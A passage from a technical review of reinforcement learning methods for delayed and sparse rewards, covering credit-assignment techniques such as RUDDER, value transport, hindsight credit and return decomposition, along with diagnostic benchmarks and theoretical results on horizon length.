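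| Hungry-thirsty | Exploration | 1 for eating, which fails when the agent is thirsty | Eating, drinking |
| Monster | Credit assignment | 1 for fighting with a weapon, −1 after touching poison, −0.1 otherwise | Getting the weapon, touching poison, winning, losing, drawing |

In all three worlds the agent learned faster and collected more extrinsic reward than the baselines, which included PPO without extra rewards, a count-based bonus, potential-based shaping and Zheng and colleagues' method. The learned weights also made sense, with positive weights for apples and the weapon, a negative weight for poison, and about the same weight for drinking as for eating.

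However, the designers chose the events by hand, and the lists supply much of what the method would otherwise have to learn. In the foraging world, the event occurs as soon as the agent eats, so a reward for it has no delay. The method only has to learn from the late rewards that one event is good and the other bad. In the monster world, the weapon is one of five candidates for reward, whereas an agent without the list has to consider every move before the fight. Wang and colleagues do not say whether Zheng and colleagues' method received the same events, so the lists may explain much of that method's lower scores.

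The worlds do not cleanly separate the obstacles either. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 10 steps reduces a reward by only 1%. Credit assignment is the greater difficulty, because the agent makes ten more moves before the reward arrives. The hungry-thirsty world has only 25 squares, so even a random agent often finds the water. A learning agent must still discover that drinking made a later meal possible, which is again mostly a credit assignment problem.

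Wang and colleagues attribute the success with drinking to the penalty that keeps weights near their starting values, which they say encourages exploration. But the penalty keeps the weight for drinking close to the designer's starting value rather than directing the agent toward anything new, so its effect depends on that value.

Wang and colleagues ran their larger tests on two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer. Hopper is a single leg that learns to hop forwards, and it normally receives a reward at every step. They instead gave it the total reward only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps, which made the reward sparse and delayed. They also defined eleven events, one for each range of the original reward. For example, event 6 occurred at a step if the original reward for that step was between 0.5 and 1.

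The agent therefore still received a rounded version of the dense reward. Rewarding each event with the midpoint of its range would recover the original reward to within 0.25 for values between −1 and 2, and the method only had to learn which ranges were better. PPO without the events received only the final total, which a discount factor of 0.99 reduced to 0.004% of its value as seen from the first step of a full-length episode. Swimmer's events came from its original reward in the same way. Both robots did better with the learned weights than with any rival method, but Wang and colleagues report no test in which PPO received the rounded rewards directly.

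## Moving late rewards back to the actions that earned them, 2018 to 2023

The robots in Wang and colleagues' last test received their whole reward at the end of the episode, and the method could divide it up only because the designers had listed events to reward. From 2018, several groups tried to do without such a list. Their programs use finished episodes to estimate which steps made a late reward more likely, then move the reward, or the credit for it, back to those steps. This addresses both delay and credit assignment but doesn't help with exploration, because a program cannot trace a reward that the agent has never received.

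### Why the last actions get too much credit

In a test task called Key-to-Door, an agent can pick up a key in the first room, which brings no reward. In the second room it collects apples for a point each. In the third it can open a door for 5 points, but only if it has the key. Suppose the agent opens the door 70 steps after picking up the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 5 points are worth 0.003 when it picks up the key, while an apple 10 steps away is worth 0.35.

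Eligibility traces favour recent steps in the same way, so the last few steps towards the door receive most of the credit for opening it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) accepts elapsed time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but treats it as a rule of thumb that learning could improve on. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls assigning credit by recency naive.

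With a discount factor of 1, the reward for opening the door keeps its full value however long the delay, but so does the reward from every apple. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) showed that when the reward from the apples varies a lot, the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the variance of that reward. If the apples' total had a standard deviation of 25 points, the agent would need about 200 episodes with the key and 200 without it before a 5-point difference in average reward was twice its standard error.

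### RUDDER: a reward for each change in the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, replaced the late reward with rewards that arrive as soon as the expected result changes. The method repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays, and the program stores complete episodes. It trains more often on those whose returns it predicted badly.
2. A neural network with a memory, called an LSTM, learns to predict the final return at every step from the episode so far.
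3. The change in this prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step.
4. At the end, a correction adds whatever the predictions missed, so that the new rewards add up to the actual return.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning method trains the agent on the new rewards.

Here are two invented episodes of Key-to-Door, without apples and with a reward of 1 for the door.

| Step | Prediction, with key | New reward | Prediction, without key | New reward |
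| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enters the first room | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the key or leaves it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Crosses the second room | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Takes a wrong turn | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reaches the door | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Correction | | 0.1 | | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

Taking the key now brings 0.7 more than leaving it, and brings it at once.

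Two tasks are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, counted from the start of the episode. Moving rewards around within an episode doesn't change their undiscounted total, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies stay the same. With discounting, a reward moved from step 500 to step 10 would count for more, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues set the discount factor to 1.

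Return-equivalence makes the new rewards safe, but doesn't make them useful. Leaving the whole reward at the end is return-equivalent too. The ideal redistribution gives each step an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t\big] = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

where the $Q$ values are those of the original task. The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero after any action. To compare two actions in a state, the agent only has to average the reward that follows each one immediately. Shaping with a perfect potential would have nearly the same effect, but a designer has to supply a potential, whereas RUDDER estimates the differences from episodes.

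A learner that treats the immediate reward as an action's whole value learns fast, but it learns the wrong values when the predictions are wrong. Counting later rewards as well prevents this, because the correction at the end makes up for any error, but waiting for that correction slows learning.

If the last screen shows the agent holding the key, the network can also predict well from that screen alone, without detecting the pickup when it happens. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To counter it, they train the network on the differences between successive steps, where the key shows up only when the agent takes it.

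They also prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay, as can the number of states a late reward affects in Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the full return. Temporal-difference learning doesn't always need exponentially many updates, though. In the chain of states described earlier, where each estimate moves halfway to its target, the first of $n$ states reaches 0.5 after $2n-1$ episodes.

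### How well RUDDER worked

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks and counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return, across 100 runs.

In the first task, an agent on a 31-by-31 grid could run away from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or first defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo learning, tree search and Q-learning with eligibility traces. Its lead over Q-learning grew exponentially with the delay.

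The second task isolates the noise that makes Monte Carlo learning difficult. The agent chooses one half of a branching tree and then moves down it at random for up to 500 steps, each of which adds its own amount to the final reward. RUDDER again learned fastest at every delay.

The third experiment compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping. Moving up and then right lost 50 points immediately but earned 150 at the end of 20 moves, while any other start earned 50. RUDDER learned exponentially faster than the shaping methods, even though their potentials came from RUDDER's redistributed rewards. The comparison left out Monte Carlo learning, which would probably have solved the task easily because nothing after the second move affects the return.

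On 52 Atari games, they added RUDDER to PPO and trained both versions for 200 million frames. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. A method with no effect would win at least 29 of 52 games about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general benefit. The results were much better in four games that they picked out for their delayed rewards:

| Game | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
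| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

These are averages over only three training runs. In Bowling, the new rewards correctly fell on the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network performs poorly on extremely long episodes and can produce spurious rewards.

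### Linking distant steps through memory

RUDDER's network has to process the whole episode. A program can also credit a late reward directly to the step that earned it, if it stores the steps and can identify the right one.

Hung and colleagues built this into *temporal value transport*. Their agent keeps a memory of every step and learns to retrieve whichever memories help it predict its return. At the door, for instance, it helps to recall whether there was a key. When the agent at a late step $j$ strongly retrieves a memory of an early step $i$, the program adds the late value estimate to the early step's usual temporal-difference target:

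$$\text{target}_i = \big[\,r_i + \gamma\,V(s_{i+1})\,\big] + \alpha\,V(s_j)$$

The factor $\alpha$ takes the place of hundreds of steps of discounting.

In the main test of value transport, the agent could first look for a coloured square hidden in a two-room maze. It then spent 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally had to pick the same colour from four squares on a wall. At 15 frames a second and a discount factor of 0.96, discounting over the apple phase alone reduced the final reward to about a hundred-millionth of its value. When each apple was worth 5 points, the total from apples had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Agents with the same memory but no value transport wandered around the maze, and did slightly better than chance at the end because they sometimes saw the square by accident. Only the agent with value transport learned to search for the square, and it also did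 so when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

The weakness of value transport is its assumption that a retrieved memory deserves credit. An agent may recall a step that had no effect on the reward, and the method will still reward that step. On tasks without long delays, value transport mostly did not hurt performance, but it lowered it slightly on one task.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn how much each past state contributes to a reward. They fit three functions so that

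$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

Here $b$ is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself, $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and $g$, between 0 and 1, switches those contributions on at the steps where they matter. Once the program has learned $c$, the agent receives $\alpha\,c(s_t) + \beta\,r_t$ at each step. It therefore gets a "synthetic return" as soon as it enters a state that usually leads to a reward much later.

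Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle under falling balls. Each episode had 20 balls, and the agent received its reward, the number of catches, only at the end. If the reward is 7 after seven catches and 12 after twelve, the sum of contributions fits best when each catch contributes 1. The agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 balls within 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. Raposo and colleagues say value transport doesn't suit this game because it doesn't divide a reward among several causes.

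The Atari game Skiing adds up the penalties for missed gates and gives them at the end. Raposo and colleagues' agent reached human level in this game in under 1.5 billion steps, while the previous record-holder, Agent57, had needed 43.5 billion. Both figures come from the best runs, and the researchers report that results varied a lot between runs and settings.

### Judging an action by its outcome

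Value functions run forwards, from an action to its expected results. Harutyunyan and colleagues turned this around. Let $h(a \mid s, y)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $y$. If this is higher than the policy's ordinary probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the action made reaching $y$ more likely. The ratio of the two weights each later reward:

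$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,S_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R_k\right]$$

The subscript $k$ means that the agent reached the later state after $k$ steps. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability and may then find a treasure worth 1. Rewards are not discounted.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the policy | 50% | 50% |
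| Chance of then finding the treasure | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the episodes that found it | 75% | 25% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Value (overall chance of 20% times the ratio) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every episode that ends at the treasure updates the values of both actions, whichever one the agent took. If the agent also finds a coin equally often on either side, the ratio for the coin is 1, so the coin adds the same amount to both values and cannot affect the choice.

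A second version of the method uses the return $Z$ in place of a later state and multiplies that return by $1-\pi/h$. A success then counts as $1 - 0.5/0.75 = 1/3$ after going left and $1 - 0.5/0.25 = -1$ after going right. So an agent that goes right and finds the treasure becomes less likely to go right again. This update is counterintuitive but correct on average, because $0.3 \times 1/3 = 0.1$ and $0.1 \times (-1) = -0.1$ are the true advantages of going left and going right.

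In one test of hindsight credit assignment, the first choice decided whether the episode ended in a reward or a penalty. The states in between all looked the same and gave random rewards with a standard deviation of up to 2. A learner that relied on estimates from those states could not tell the two paths apart. Learning from full returns worked, but got worse as the noise increased. Over 100 runs, the state-based version of hindsight credit was the most robust to the noise. The return-based version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it first had to learn how the noise was distributed.

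All this assumes that the program knows $h$. In the earlier task with 100 choices, only the 37th of which matters, the true ratio for each of the other 99 is 1, so an update using a perfect $h$ would not change them. But after 100 episodes with 50 wins, the observed share of wins in which the program pressed a given button is typically off by 7 percentage points through luck. The noise that was in the policy update is now in the estimate of $h$. However, learning $h$ is an ordinary prediction problem, and a neural network can share what it learns between similar states. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still lists learning $h$ efficiently from limited data as an open question.

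### Taking luck out of the return

Much of the noise in a return comes from events that the agent did not cause. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the odds are even beforehand. An ordinary baseline is then 0, and learning from the win makes all of Alice's mistakes more likely. If a team with Megan wins 90% of its games, a baseline that accounts for her is 0.8, so the win counts for only 0.2.

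The program therefore summarises what happened later in the episode as $\Phi_t$ and uses $G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)$ as the advantage. The summary must contain no information about the action. If it did, the baseline could predict the return from the action, the advantage would shrink towards zero, and the action would get too little credit for its effect on the return. Mesnard and colleagues train a second network to predict the action from the summary, and penalise the summary when the prediction improves on the policy's own probabilities. They prove that when the summary is independent of the action, the policy gradient remains correct on average and the advantage estimates vary no more than before. AlphaStar's value function applied the same idea with hand-picked information, including the opponent's hidden units.

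Their main experiment was a Key-to-Door task in which each of ten apples was worth 1 point in some episodes and 10 in others, at random. An agent that collected all the apples scored 10 or 100 points before it reached the door, which was worth 1. A standard actor-critic program needed about three billion steps to open the door in 80% of episodes. The counterfactual method reached that rate much sooner and also beat both versions of hindsight credit. When every apple was worth 1, the standard program and the counterfactual method both solved the task perfectly, but hindsight credit performed poorly, probably because of errors in $h$. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the counterfactual method did worse than usual because its summary still contained a little information about the action.

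*Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits the return into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part that the agent did not control. This split also allows the agent to learn from episodes generated by another policy.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average amount it adds to a group's result. The test has 100 steps. An early action selects either a "luck" branch, which soon gives a reward half the time whatever the agent does, or a "skill" branch, where the reward depends on the last action. An agent that gets the last action right earns twice as much on average from the skill branch, but methods that can't assign credit across the delay end up choosing the luck branch. Hindsight credit fails for a different reason. Both branches end in the same observation, so the final state doesn't show which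 one the agent chose. The Shapley method outperformed all the other methods tested when the rewards were very noisy, because the same noise appears in both of the outcomes it compares and cancels out.

### Spreading the return evenly

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, make no attempt to find out which steps mattered. Every step of an episode receives the same share of credit, and the reward for an action in a state is the average over all the episodes that contain it:

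$$r_g(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} \frac{R(\tau)-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of such episodes, and the fraction rescales each return to lie between 0 and 1.

Averaging across episodes reveals which actions affect the reward. In the task with 100 choices, every button pressed in a winning episode gets a 1, including the 99 that had no effect. But over many episodes of random play, the irrelevant buttons all average 0.5, while on the 37th choice the winning button averages 1 and the losing one 0. The averaged reward also arrives immediately, and the method has no extra network that could make mistakes. On a 50-by-50 grid where the agent learned its distance from the goal only after 150 steps, useful rewards gradually formed along the diagonal towards the goal, and Q-learning did better with them than with the original reward. Gangwani and colleagues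 also found the method reliable on simulated robots. It probably suits walking robots well because most steps contribute about equally to the distance covered.

The average measures association, though, not cause, so a victory lap that only winners run would get a high reward. Episode length can also distort the result, because every step receives the full rescaled return. Without discounting, a perfect 10-step episode collects a total reward of 10, while a 100-step episode with a rescaled return of only 0.5 collects 50.

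A middle course is to learn a reward $\hat r$ for each step by making the sum match the return, which means minimising

$$\Big(R - \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

This can separate causes that usually occur together, but each update has to process the whole episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a variant that needs less computation because it fits the return from a random selection of steps. If only one step is selected, the best fit is an average of returns, as it is when the return is spread evenly over the steps.

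*SpikeCredit* (2026) divides reward among steps for four simulated robots that receive their total reward, or return, only at the end. The policy is a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses and keep a fading trace of recent input. A scoring network converts these signals into weights that add up to 1, and each step receives its weight times the return. Final returns were 8 to 19 times as high as when the same policy network received the whole reward at the end. On all four robots, average final returns were also higher than when the reward was spread evenly across steps. On the Swimmer robot, they were more than double what the policy network achieved with the original reward at every step.

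Much of this success seems to come from a simpler part of the system, a linear formula fitted to the episode's return. It estimates each step's reward from the robot's state, the change in that state and the effort of the action, and the scoring network then learns to follow it. Without the formula, the average return of the four-legged robot Ant fell from 1,670 to 193. The original rewards in these tasks consist mainly of forward speed, a penalty for effort and, for most of the robots, a constant bonus for staying upright. The formula's inputs therefore contain most of the information needed to rebuild the original reward, which they would not if the reward depended on a key picked up hundreds of steps earlier.

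### The agent still has to succeed first

All these methods learn from differences between episodes, so they need some episodes that went better than others. Until random play first opens the 20-press lock, every episode returns zero. RUDDER's network therefore correctly predicts zero at every step, hindsight credit assignment has no successful outcome to assign credit for, and spreading the return evenly gives each step zero.

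This situation does not arise in the published tests. In one task used by Raposo and colleagues, the agent had to visit a certain state to earn a later reward, and random play reached that state in 0.8% of episodes. Hung and colleagues explain that their agent first picked up the key in Key-to-Door by accident, in a few episodes. It needed those episodes to learn to recall the key at the door, and it needed that recall before value could flow back to the pickup.

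Human play can supply successes missing from the agent's own experience. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose training RUDDER's network on recordings of experts, so that it can reward the agent for taking the experts' key actions even in episodes that later fail. Align-RUDDER, a 2022 successor, learns its reward redistribution from a few demonstrations.

A handful of successes may not show what caused them. If the agent jumped just before taking the key in every successful episode so far, the jump and the key predict the door equally well. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method determines which of two such states gets the credit. To find out, the agent has to try one without the other, which again requires exploration.

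## Separating the obstacles and finding how they interact, 2018 to 2024

When an agent fails at a game like Montezuma's Revenge, its score does not show whether it never found the reward or found it but could not learn which actions had earned it. From 2018, researchers built small tasks that let them make one obstacle harder while holding the others nearly constant. They also looked for ways to measure the obstacles, and proved that a long task need not take many more episodes to learn than a short one. This work clarified how the obstacles affect each other, and how a remedy for one can make another worse.

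### The Behaviour Suite

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small experiments that each test one or a few abilities. Experimenters can enlarge many of the tasks step by step to find the size at which an agent starts to fail.

*Deep sea* tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N$ by $N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right has a penalty of $0.01/N$ and moves left have none, but an agent that moves right at every step receives a reward of 1 at the end. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

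On a grid with $N$ rows, random play earns the reward once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in $10^{15}$ on the largest grid, which has 50 rows. The agents had 10,000 episodes. The small penalty for moving right makes the reward even harder to find for an agent that learns from the penalty. The DQN agent took random actions on 5% of steps, so once it had learned to avoid the penalty, it would move right on only 2.5% of steps. On a 10-row grid, it would then find the reward about once in $10^{16}$ episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for random play.

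Of the three agents tested, only bootstrapped DQN handled large grids. It trains several value estimates, which differ for states the agent has rarely visited, and follows one of them for a whole episode. If that estimate overrates the far corner, the agent keeps heading there, whereas separate random actions mostly cancel out. The method failed on large grids with fewer than ten estimates, and 30 worked little better than ten.

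*Umbrella length* tests credit assignment. The agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella. According to *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021), the agent then passes through a chain of unrelated states with random rewards of 1 or −1, and at the end receives 1 if its decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. Exploration is easy, because a random choice is right half the time. But the sum of 100 random rewards has a standard deviation of 10, and this noise hides the 2-point difference between a right and a wrong decision, much as the apples do in Key-to-Door. Another experiment, *discounting chain*, tests whether the agent's discount factor lets it look far enough ahead.

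The three agents had different weaknesses:

| Agent | Exploration | Credit assignment | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | Very poor | Quite good | Very poor |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Much better | About the same as DQN | Very poor |
| Actor-critic with a recurrent network | Poor | Usually worse than DQN | Good up to 30 steps |

The memory limit was 30 steps because training passed errors back through only 30 steps of the recurrent network. DQN's result for credit assignment is less impressive than it looks because that group of tasks also includes easy ones, such as catching a falling block.

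Deep sea tests credit assignment as well as exploration, because an agent that has found the reward must still pass the credit back through all $N$ moves. But DQN and bootstrapped DQN learn values in much the same way, so the large difference between them on this task probably comes from exploration.

### Separating memory from credit assignment

An agent may fail to use an early clue because it forgot the clue or because it never learned that looking for it was worthwhile. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) defined a length for each of these problems. The *memory length* is how far back an agent must look to act well. The *credit assignment length* is the number of steps before the best action has earned more total reward than any alternative. If the only reward comes at step 500, the credit assignment length at the start is 500.

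By these measures, umbrella length tests only credit assignment, because the agent needs no memory of earlier steps. Several mazes designed as memory tests turned out to also require credit assignment over the whole episode.

Ni and colleagues therefore built two versions of a T-shaped maze, a long corridor ending in a junction with a goal on one side. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which side the goal is on and must remember this until the junction. It receives a small penalty for each step it falls behind, so it gets immediate feedback on whether it is walking correctly. In the active version, the clue is one square to the left of the start. The agent has to step left to see it, and that step brings no advantage until the agent turns toward the goal at the junction.

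Ni and colleagues compared an LSTM, which passes a summary of the past from one step to the next, with a Transformer, which can access every earlier step directly. In the passive maze, the LSTM began to fail when the clue was 250 steps old, but the Transformer still succeeded after 1,500 steps. In the active maze, both failed at a length of 250. The agents reached the junction, so they had learned to walk the corridor, and the Transformer's success in the passive maze showed that it could remember for long enough. The researchers conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

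They found the same pattern in a pixel-based version of Key-to-Door, where they varied the time spent collecting apples between the key and the door. Transformers did better than LSTMs when the credit assignment length was around 100, but both had low success rates at 250. Extra layers helped only at the shorter lengths, and four layers were no better than two. The networks were small and trained for at most 10 million steps, so the experiments do not rule out better results with larger networks.

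Rewards along the way can also make it harder to learn what to remember. In another pixel task, the agent saw a colour at the start, collected apples and then had to choose the matching colour. Longer episodes contained more apples, which made the final reward a smaller part of the total. Transformers collected many more apples than LSTMs, but at memory lengths over 120 they chose the right colour only slightly more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

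### Depth, density and breadth

Pignatelli and colleagues classify credit assignment problems by three properties of the task. One is *depth*, the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. A task may be deep because the action works only if the right actions follow, as when an agent picks up a key and must carry it to a door, or because the outcome arrives late whatever the agent does next.

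*Density* is how much actions influence outcomes. It is low when chance largely determines what happens or when only a few sequences of actions reach the goal. *Breadth* is the number of different routes to the same outcome. High breadth usually helps an agent succeed, but the credit it assigns to actions can be inaccurate. Commonly used agents stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so they never learn how good the others are.

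To measure low density, Pignatelli and colleagues use a version of *information sparsity*, which *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* introduced because counting rewards can mislead. Adding 1 to the reward at every step makes any sparse reward dense, yet tells the agent nothing new. (This assumes that all episodes have the same length. In the 20-press lock, a wrong press ends the attempt, so a constant reward for every press would pay the agent for getting further and make the lock much easier.)

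The alternative is to measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its return:

$$\mathcal{I}(A;Z\mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $Z$ is the return from the current step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in bits, how much the distribution of returns after a particular action differs from the distribution in that state when the action is unknown. The formula averages this difference over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes. A task is information-sparse if this average is tiny for every policy the agent might start with.

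For random play in the three small tasks from the start of the report, the averages are:

| Task | Information per action |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden cause (100 choices, one of which matters) | 0.01 bits |
| Delay (one choice, then 500 forced steps) | 0.002 bits |
| Lock (20 correct presses) | 0.00001 bits |

The first two tasks each supply one bit per episode, spread over many actions, and the lock supplies almost nothing. Discounting doesn't change these figures because, without noise, a return of 0.0066 is as easy to tell from zero as a return of 1. The measure therefore shows how much there is to learn from random play, not how well a particular method will learn it.

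The definition in Pignatelli and colleagues' survey takes the highest value over all policies, not only the initial ones. Under a policy that gets the first 19 presses of the lock right and chooses the last at random, the final press carries one bit, an average of 0.05 bits per press. The lock is therefore not especially sparse by this definition. It is extremely sparse by the original one because an initial policy hardly ever opens it, which is a problem of exploration.

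### Long tasks do not have to need more episodes

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to learn a task must grow at least polynomially with the length of an episode, even if the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. A sparse-reward task that gives a single reward of 1 for winning satisfies that limit. Wang, Du and Yang refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) by proving that the number of episodes need grow only with the logarithm of the length, although their algorithm took exponential time to run.

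Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, achieved this with a practical running time. They measured *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their bound is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A\big)$$

where the symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the episode length. The first term matches the lowest regret possible in a *contextual bandit*, a task in which every episode has only one step. With 21 states, two actions and a million episodes, the formula gives a total of about 7,400, or 0.007 per episode.

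This is possible because the agent only has to learn what each action does in each state, which makes $S \times A$ things to learn. If the rules are the same at every step, a longer episode doesn't add to that list. Exploration bonuses make sure the agent tries every action that might matter. The agent then calculates the best policy from its records, so tracing a late reward back to an early action takes computation but no extra episodes. If the rules could change from step to step, both the list and the regret would grow with the length of the episode.

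Later work removed even the logarithm. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) gave the first such bound for an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved it to $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3)$. For 21 states and two actions, the second term is about 300 billion, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has played hundreds of billions of episodes.

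These results do not help ordinary deep agents much. They assume the agent can see the full state and keep a record for each state, while a video game may have many millions of states. They count episodes rather than steps, so an episode of a million steps counts as one. They also apply to agents that explore systematically, whereas DQN and PPO mostly explore by acting at random, which can take exponentially long.

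### What the effective horizon predicts

Random exploration still often works because in many tasks the effective horizon, or how far ahead an agent needs to look, is short. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) introduced this measure in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* after studying 155 tasks without randomness, taken from Atari games, Procgen video games and small grid worlds. They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state, up to tens of millions per task, to calculate exact values.

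In 104 of the tasks, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward if it played at random afterwards. PPO solved 80 of these tasks within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

For tasks that need some planning, consider a simple program that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. It repeats this for every step of the episode. The effective horizon is

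$$H = \min_k\big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of continuations that gives the program at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For an episode of $T$ steps, the program needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience. In the worst case $H$ is close to $T$.

The lock is close to that worst case, with an effective horizon of about 20. In the hidden-cause task the effective horizon is 1. The program tests both buttons at each of the 100 choices, with one random continuation each, and finds the important choice in 200 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a task rewards every correct action, moving all those rewards to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon unchanged. By this measure, a task is hard when random play rarely succeeds, and delaying the reward does not by itself make it harder.

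The predictions matched real agents fairly well, with a correlation between predicted and actual training time of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. A bound for agents that explore systematically had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.31, although its predictions were slightly closer in size to the actual times. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN learned them in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives $10^{25}$.

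Its predictions about reward shaping were weaker. In 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change was typically wrong by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, so Laidlaw and colleagues seem too generous in calling the predictions accurate.

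The measure also leaves out what a neural network learns about one state from similar ones. This first version covers only deterministic tasks, which excludes the umbrella task, where randomness makes credit assignment difficult.

### Rare successes and what the agent does with them

An agent must succeed at least once before it can assign credit for success, and it usually needs more than one success to learn. Pignatelli and colleagues call it a fundamental open question what minimum share of episodes must succeed for a method to learn. They suggest comparing methods by this minimum, since a method that can learn from fewer successes needs less exploration. The minimum would also help diagnose failures, because an agent that has had enough successes and still does not learn has a problem with credit assignment.

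An agent with weak credit assignment makes poor use of the successes it finds while exploring. Pignatelli and colleagues cite studies in which common agents, including DQN and PPO, learned little from a few isolated successes. Two remedies replay the successes more often. *Prioritised experience replay* favours steps whose outcome differed most from the agent's prediction, and *self-imitation learning* trains the agent to repeat its best episodes. Both led to large improvements without giving the agent any new information about the task.

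The lock shows why replay can matter. Suppose a policy-gradient agent learns from its first success only once, which raises the probability of each correct press from 50% to 55%. Its chance of opening the lock rises from one in a million to one in 156,000, so it may still wait a very long time for its next success. If it instead replays the first success until each probability reaches 90%, it opens the lock about once in eight attempts.

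Better credit assignment therefore leads to more successes, which improve credit assignment further. The same dependence can keep an agent from getting started. In the active T-shaped maze, the clue is useless until the agent has learned to act on it at the junction, which it can learn only from episodes in which it fetched the clue. At first the agent finds the goal half the time whether or not it fetches the clue, so it has no reason to keep fetching it.

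### Remedies that interfere with each other

Random actions help an agent explore, but they also cause the derailment that Go-Explore was built to avoid, which lowers the returns that follow good early actions. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for opening a 50-press lock. It knows the combination, but random exploration causes a mistake on 5% of presses, and one mistake ends the attempt. It opens the lock in $0.95^{50} = 7.7\%$ of episodes, and even after a correct first press its chance of success is only 8.1%. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.2 at the start, a method that estimates the value of actions from the returns that followed them would rank this above trying the lock, although an agent that made no mistakes would earn more from the lock.

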